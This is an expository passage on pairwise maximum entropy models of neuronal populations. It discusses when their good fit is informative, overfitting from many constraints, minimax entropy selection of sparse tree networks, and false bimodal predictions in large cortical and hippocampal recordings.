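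Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, showed that such extrapolations have little meaning. If these trends continued, the entropy H of N cells would be proportional to N(1 − N/200), which peaks at 100 cells and then falls. But adding a cell can't reduce the joint entropy, so the trends must break down by 100 cells.

Their more important objection concerns the 90 percent itself. Let r be the average probability that a cell fires in a given window. If Nr is well below 1, the errors of the two models are approximately

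D(p‖p₁) ≈ a N(N − 1) r² and D(p‖p₂) ≈ b N(N − 1)(N − 2) r³,

where a depends on the correlations between pairs and b on those among pairs and trios. The share of the error that the pairwise model fails to remove is then (b/a)(N − 2)r.

Trios of rarely firing cells hardly ever fire together. If independent cells each fire in 2 percent of windows, a given pair fires together in one window in 2,500 and a given trio in one in 125,000. The pairwise model therefore has very little room for error and fits well whatever the true distribution is, so its good fit gives no information about larger groups.

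Only groups much larger than 1/r cells can provide a real test, where r is the average number of spikes per cell in each time window. The retinal cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second. At one spike a second and 20-millisecond windows, r is 0.02 and the crossover is at 50 cells. Roudi and colleagues concluded that most groups studied until then were too small.

When cells fire often, the pairwise model can miss all of the dependence among them. Suppose that three cells each fire half the time and that the number firing is always zero or two. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so all three are independent in the pairwise model. But the states of any two cells determine the third, so the model's entropy is too high by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

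Shortening the windows can make r as small as we like, which moves the crossover to larger groups of cells. With windows of 1 millisecond, the crossover for cells that fire once a second is at 1,000 cells. But the model treats successive windows as independent, and this becomes less plausible as they get shorter, because a cell's activity in one millisecond affects its activity in the next.

### Evidence from larger groups

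Pairwise models may fit well for reasons other than low firing rates. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) finds that they also describe random networks with strong connections surprisingly well. It leaves open whether this explains the results from real cells.

Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, tested larger groups, using about two hours of data from 495 cells in the visual and auditory cortex of rats. Including pairwise correlations removed nearly all of the independent model's error in very small groups, but only about 60% of it for 20 cells and 20% for 40. The share then stayed roughly level up to 100 cells.

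A low share can mean that both models are good or that both are bad. Olsen and colleagues illustrate this with one group of 15 cells:

| Window | Error with independent cells, in nats | Error with pairs | Error with pairs and trios | Share removed by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.0175 | 0.0068 | 0.0063 | 0.61 |
| 80 milliseconds | 0.3082 | 0.1551 | 0.1165 | 0.50 |

The independent model fits well when time windows are short, so including correlations among pairs or trios of cells improves it little. The pairwise model has a substantial error when windows are long, and adding trios reduces that error by a quarter.

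The fall to 0.2 may be partly an artefact of limited data. Olsen and colleagues estimated H from the frequencies of the patterns in about 450,000 windows. An entropy calculated this way cannot exceed log 450,000, or 13.0 nats, however many cells there are. Their estimate stopped rising at about 40 cells, although the true entropy normally keeps rising as a group grows. Underestimating H makes H₁ − H too large and the share too small. Olsen and colleagues report that limited data did not substantially affect their results, but the flat entropy curve makes this hard to accept for the largest groups.

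### Measuring 5,050 averages

Researchers can fit the pairwise model even when they cannot estimate the true entropy, because the fit needs only the averages for single cells and pairs. For 100 cells there are 5,050 of these averages. If the pairwise model is correct, fitting it to 10,000 independent samples gives an entropy that is too low by about 5,050/20,000, or 0.25 nats. The fitted model therefore appears 0.25 nats better than the best pairwise model, although it is actually 0.25 nats worse.

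If the model is wrong, the error can be much larger. With 15 variables, Macke, Murray and Latham found increases that would turn 0.25 nats into 0.6 for their weaker correlations and 1.7 for their stronger ones, though these increases may not carry over to 100 cells. Successive windows also tend to resemble each other, so a recording with 10,000 windows contains fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

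Many of the 4,950 correlations are not worth including. Taken alone, a weak correlation ρ between two cells lowers the entropy by about ρ²/2, but measuring it from N samples adds an overfitting penalty of about 1/(2N). Including it therefore improves the model only if ρ is larger than 1/√N, which is about its standard error. With 10,000 samples, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.01. Many in the retina were weaker than this or not much stronger.

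The problem grows quickly with the number of cells. A recording of 1,485 cells has about 1.1 million pairs, and with 70,000 independent samples, using every pair as a constraint would add an estimation error of nearly 8 nats. One remedy is to relax the constraints, as the species mappers did, and another is to keep only the most useful correlations.

### Choosing the constraints that leave the least entropy

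One way to choose is Zhu, Wu and Mumford's minimax entropy rule, which selects the set of k constraints whose maximum entropy distribution has the lowest entropy.

Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, illustrate the rule with three variables that can each equal 1 or −1. The true probabilities are proportional to exp(3x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₃), and the possible constraints are the expected values of the three products. The maximum entropy for several choices is:

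| Products constrained | Maximum entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 2.079 |
| x₁x₃ | 1.779 |
| x₂x₃ | 1.748 |
| x₁x₂ | 1.468 |
| x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ | 1.1364 |
| All three | 1.1346 |

If only one constraint is allowed, the rule picks x₁x₂, and if two are allowed, it adds x₂x₃. The third correlation is also strong, at −0.73, but the other two already imply −0.74. Including it lowers the entropy by just 0.0018 nats, so it would improve the estimate only with more than about 280 samples. The rule measures how much a correlation adds to the others, which can be very different from its strength.

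For large groups of cells, nobody can try every set of constraints. Carcamo and colleagues recommend a greedy search, which at each step adds the constraint that lowers the entropy most. This can miss the best combination, and each step may require slow simulations to fit the multipliers.

Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, found a case they could solve exactly. They kept every cell's firing rate but only those correlations that form a tree, a network that connects all the cells without any loops. The entropy is then H₁, the entropy the cells would have if they fired independently, minus the sum of the mutual information along the links. The mutual information between two cells is how much knowing the state of one reduces the entropy of the other, and they could estimate it for each pair without fitting the whole model.

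The best tree is the one whose connections have the largest total mutual information. A simple procedure always finds it, even though 1,485 cells allow more than 10⁴⁷⁰³ possible trees. The procedure starts with one cell and repeatedly adds the cell that has the most mutual information with any cell already in the tree.

In a recording of a mouse's hippocampus, taken at 30 images a second for 39 minutes, the best tree lowered the entropy by 18.2 nats, or 14.4 percent of H₁, as much as learning the states of 214 randomly chosen cells. This was more than 50 times the reduction from a random tree and more than twice that from a tree linking physically close cells. The best tree used only about 0.1 percent of the pairs, yet it predicted most of the excess of moments when 50 or more cells were active together.

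Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, extended the exact calculation to some networks with loops, in which each new cell connects to two earlier ones. They studied 45 recordings of about 10,000 cells each from the visual system of mice. Using 0.04 percent of the pairs, their networks removed 10.9 percent of H₁, compared with 0.5 percent for random networks of the same kind. The best trees removed about 9 percent with half as many correlations, so most of the benefit came from each cell's first link.

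These sparse models work because a few pairs share far more information than the rest, but they can misrepresent the network. In the hippocampus, most pairs of cells were negatively correlated, yet the multipliers in the best tree were almost all positive, because the rule selected the strongest correlations and those were positive. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that the tree underestimates the weak and negative correlations. Someone who read it as a wiring diagram would miss most of the cells' tendency to avoid firing together.

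### When to stop

The minimax rule can rank sets of constraints of the same size, but it can't determine how large the set should be. Adding a constraint never raises the maximum entropy, so the rule alone always favours adding more, even if they only fit accidents of the sample. Carcamo and colleagues point out that if any feature is allowed, the lowest entropy comes from reproducing the observed frequencies of whole patterns. For a large group of cells, the resulting model would give zero probability to nearly every pattern that might occur next.

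The trees stop at 1,484 correlations for a different reason. One more link would create a loop, and the exact calculation would no longer work. This limit keeps the number of constraints small, but it doesn't depend on how many the data can support.

Searching through a million pairs also makes chance correlations look more significant than they are. The earlier rule for a single measured constraint was to add it if it lowers the fitted entropy by more than 1/N. About 16 percent of unrelated pairs would pass that test by chance, or about 173,000 if all 1.1 million pairs were unrelated. Keeping the risk of admitting any unrelated pair to 5 percent would require a threshold of about 15/N.

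Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints*, propose keeping only constraints whose effect on the entropy is larger than sampling noise would explain. They judge this with the same chi-squared law as Jaynes's concentration theorem. On data simulated from an Ising model, most selection procedures agreed when the sample was large. But a study of thousands of cells usually has too little data to rely on that agreement, and any such test must also account for the number of pairs searched.

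We can estimate how much of the hippocampus result might be due to chance. If the cells were unrelated and all 70,000 images were independent, the best tree would still appear to lower the entropy by roughly 0.12 nats. If only one image a second were independent, the apparent drop would be about 3.7 nats. Lynn and colleagues found a drop of 18.2 nats, well above either figure, after correcting their mutual information estimates for the limited data. So the tree as a whole reflects real structure, though some of its weaker links may not.

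Held-out data would give a more direct answer. A researcher could choose the correlations and fit the multipliers on one part of the recording, then add constraints only while the log loss on another part falls. The parts should be long blocks of time, because splitting the images at random would put nearly identical images from the same moment in both parts, and an overfitted model would pass the test.

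### A second peak that the cells don't show

More data and careful selection don't help if the allowed features are the wrong kind. The simplest model of a large group of cells fixes only the mean and variance of the number firing at once. Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025), in *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons*, found that this model fails badly on real recordings. It predicts that the whole network switches between near silence and very high activity, which the cells don't do.

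In the recordings, the number of active cells is usually low, but a long tail of busier moments makes the variance large. The model can produce a large variance only through a term that grows with the square of the number of active cells. If that term is strong enough, it also makes very high activity probable, which gives the model's distribution a second peak.

Fixing every pairwise correlation doesn't necessarily remove the fault, because those correlations and the firing rates also fix the variance of the number of cells firing at once. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that, beyond a critical size, pairwise models of cortical cells also predict a second peak, with up to 90 percent of the cells active at once. Even with about 50 cells, the usual fitting method can get stuck near one peak, so a researcher may not notice the other.

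One solution is to constrain the probability of every possible number of active cells, as well as the correlations between pairs. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* uses models of this kind for groups of 100 and 120 cells. These models have to match the observed distribution of the number of active cells, so they can't have a false second peak in it.

Di Carlo and colleagues apply the same idea to a weighted sum of the cells' activity. They choose the weights that capture the most variation, then constrain the sum's whole distribution, estimated from a histogram with 32 bins. For 1,416 cells in the mouse hippocampus, this lowers the entropy by 5.8 nats, about 5 percent of H₁ and as much as the entropy of 70 typical cells. The second peak disappears. The model also predicts the long tail in the distribution of the number of active cells, up to moments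 when 4.2 percent of the cells fire together, even though it wasn't constrained to match that distribution.

The model does much worse on the weighted sum that captures the next most variation, where its predictions are close to those for independent cells. Di Carlo and colleagues plan to constrain several sums at once, and about a hundred of them each lower the entropy by more than the average entropy of a single cell. But counting only 32 bins per sum understates the risk of overfitting, because each sum also has 1,416 weights that come from the same recording. The choice of weights can overfit even when there is plenty of data for the histogram.
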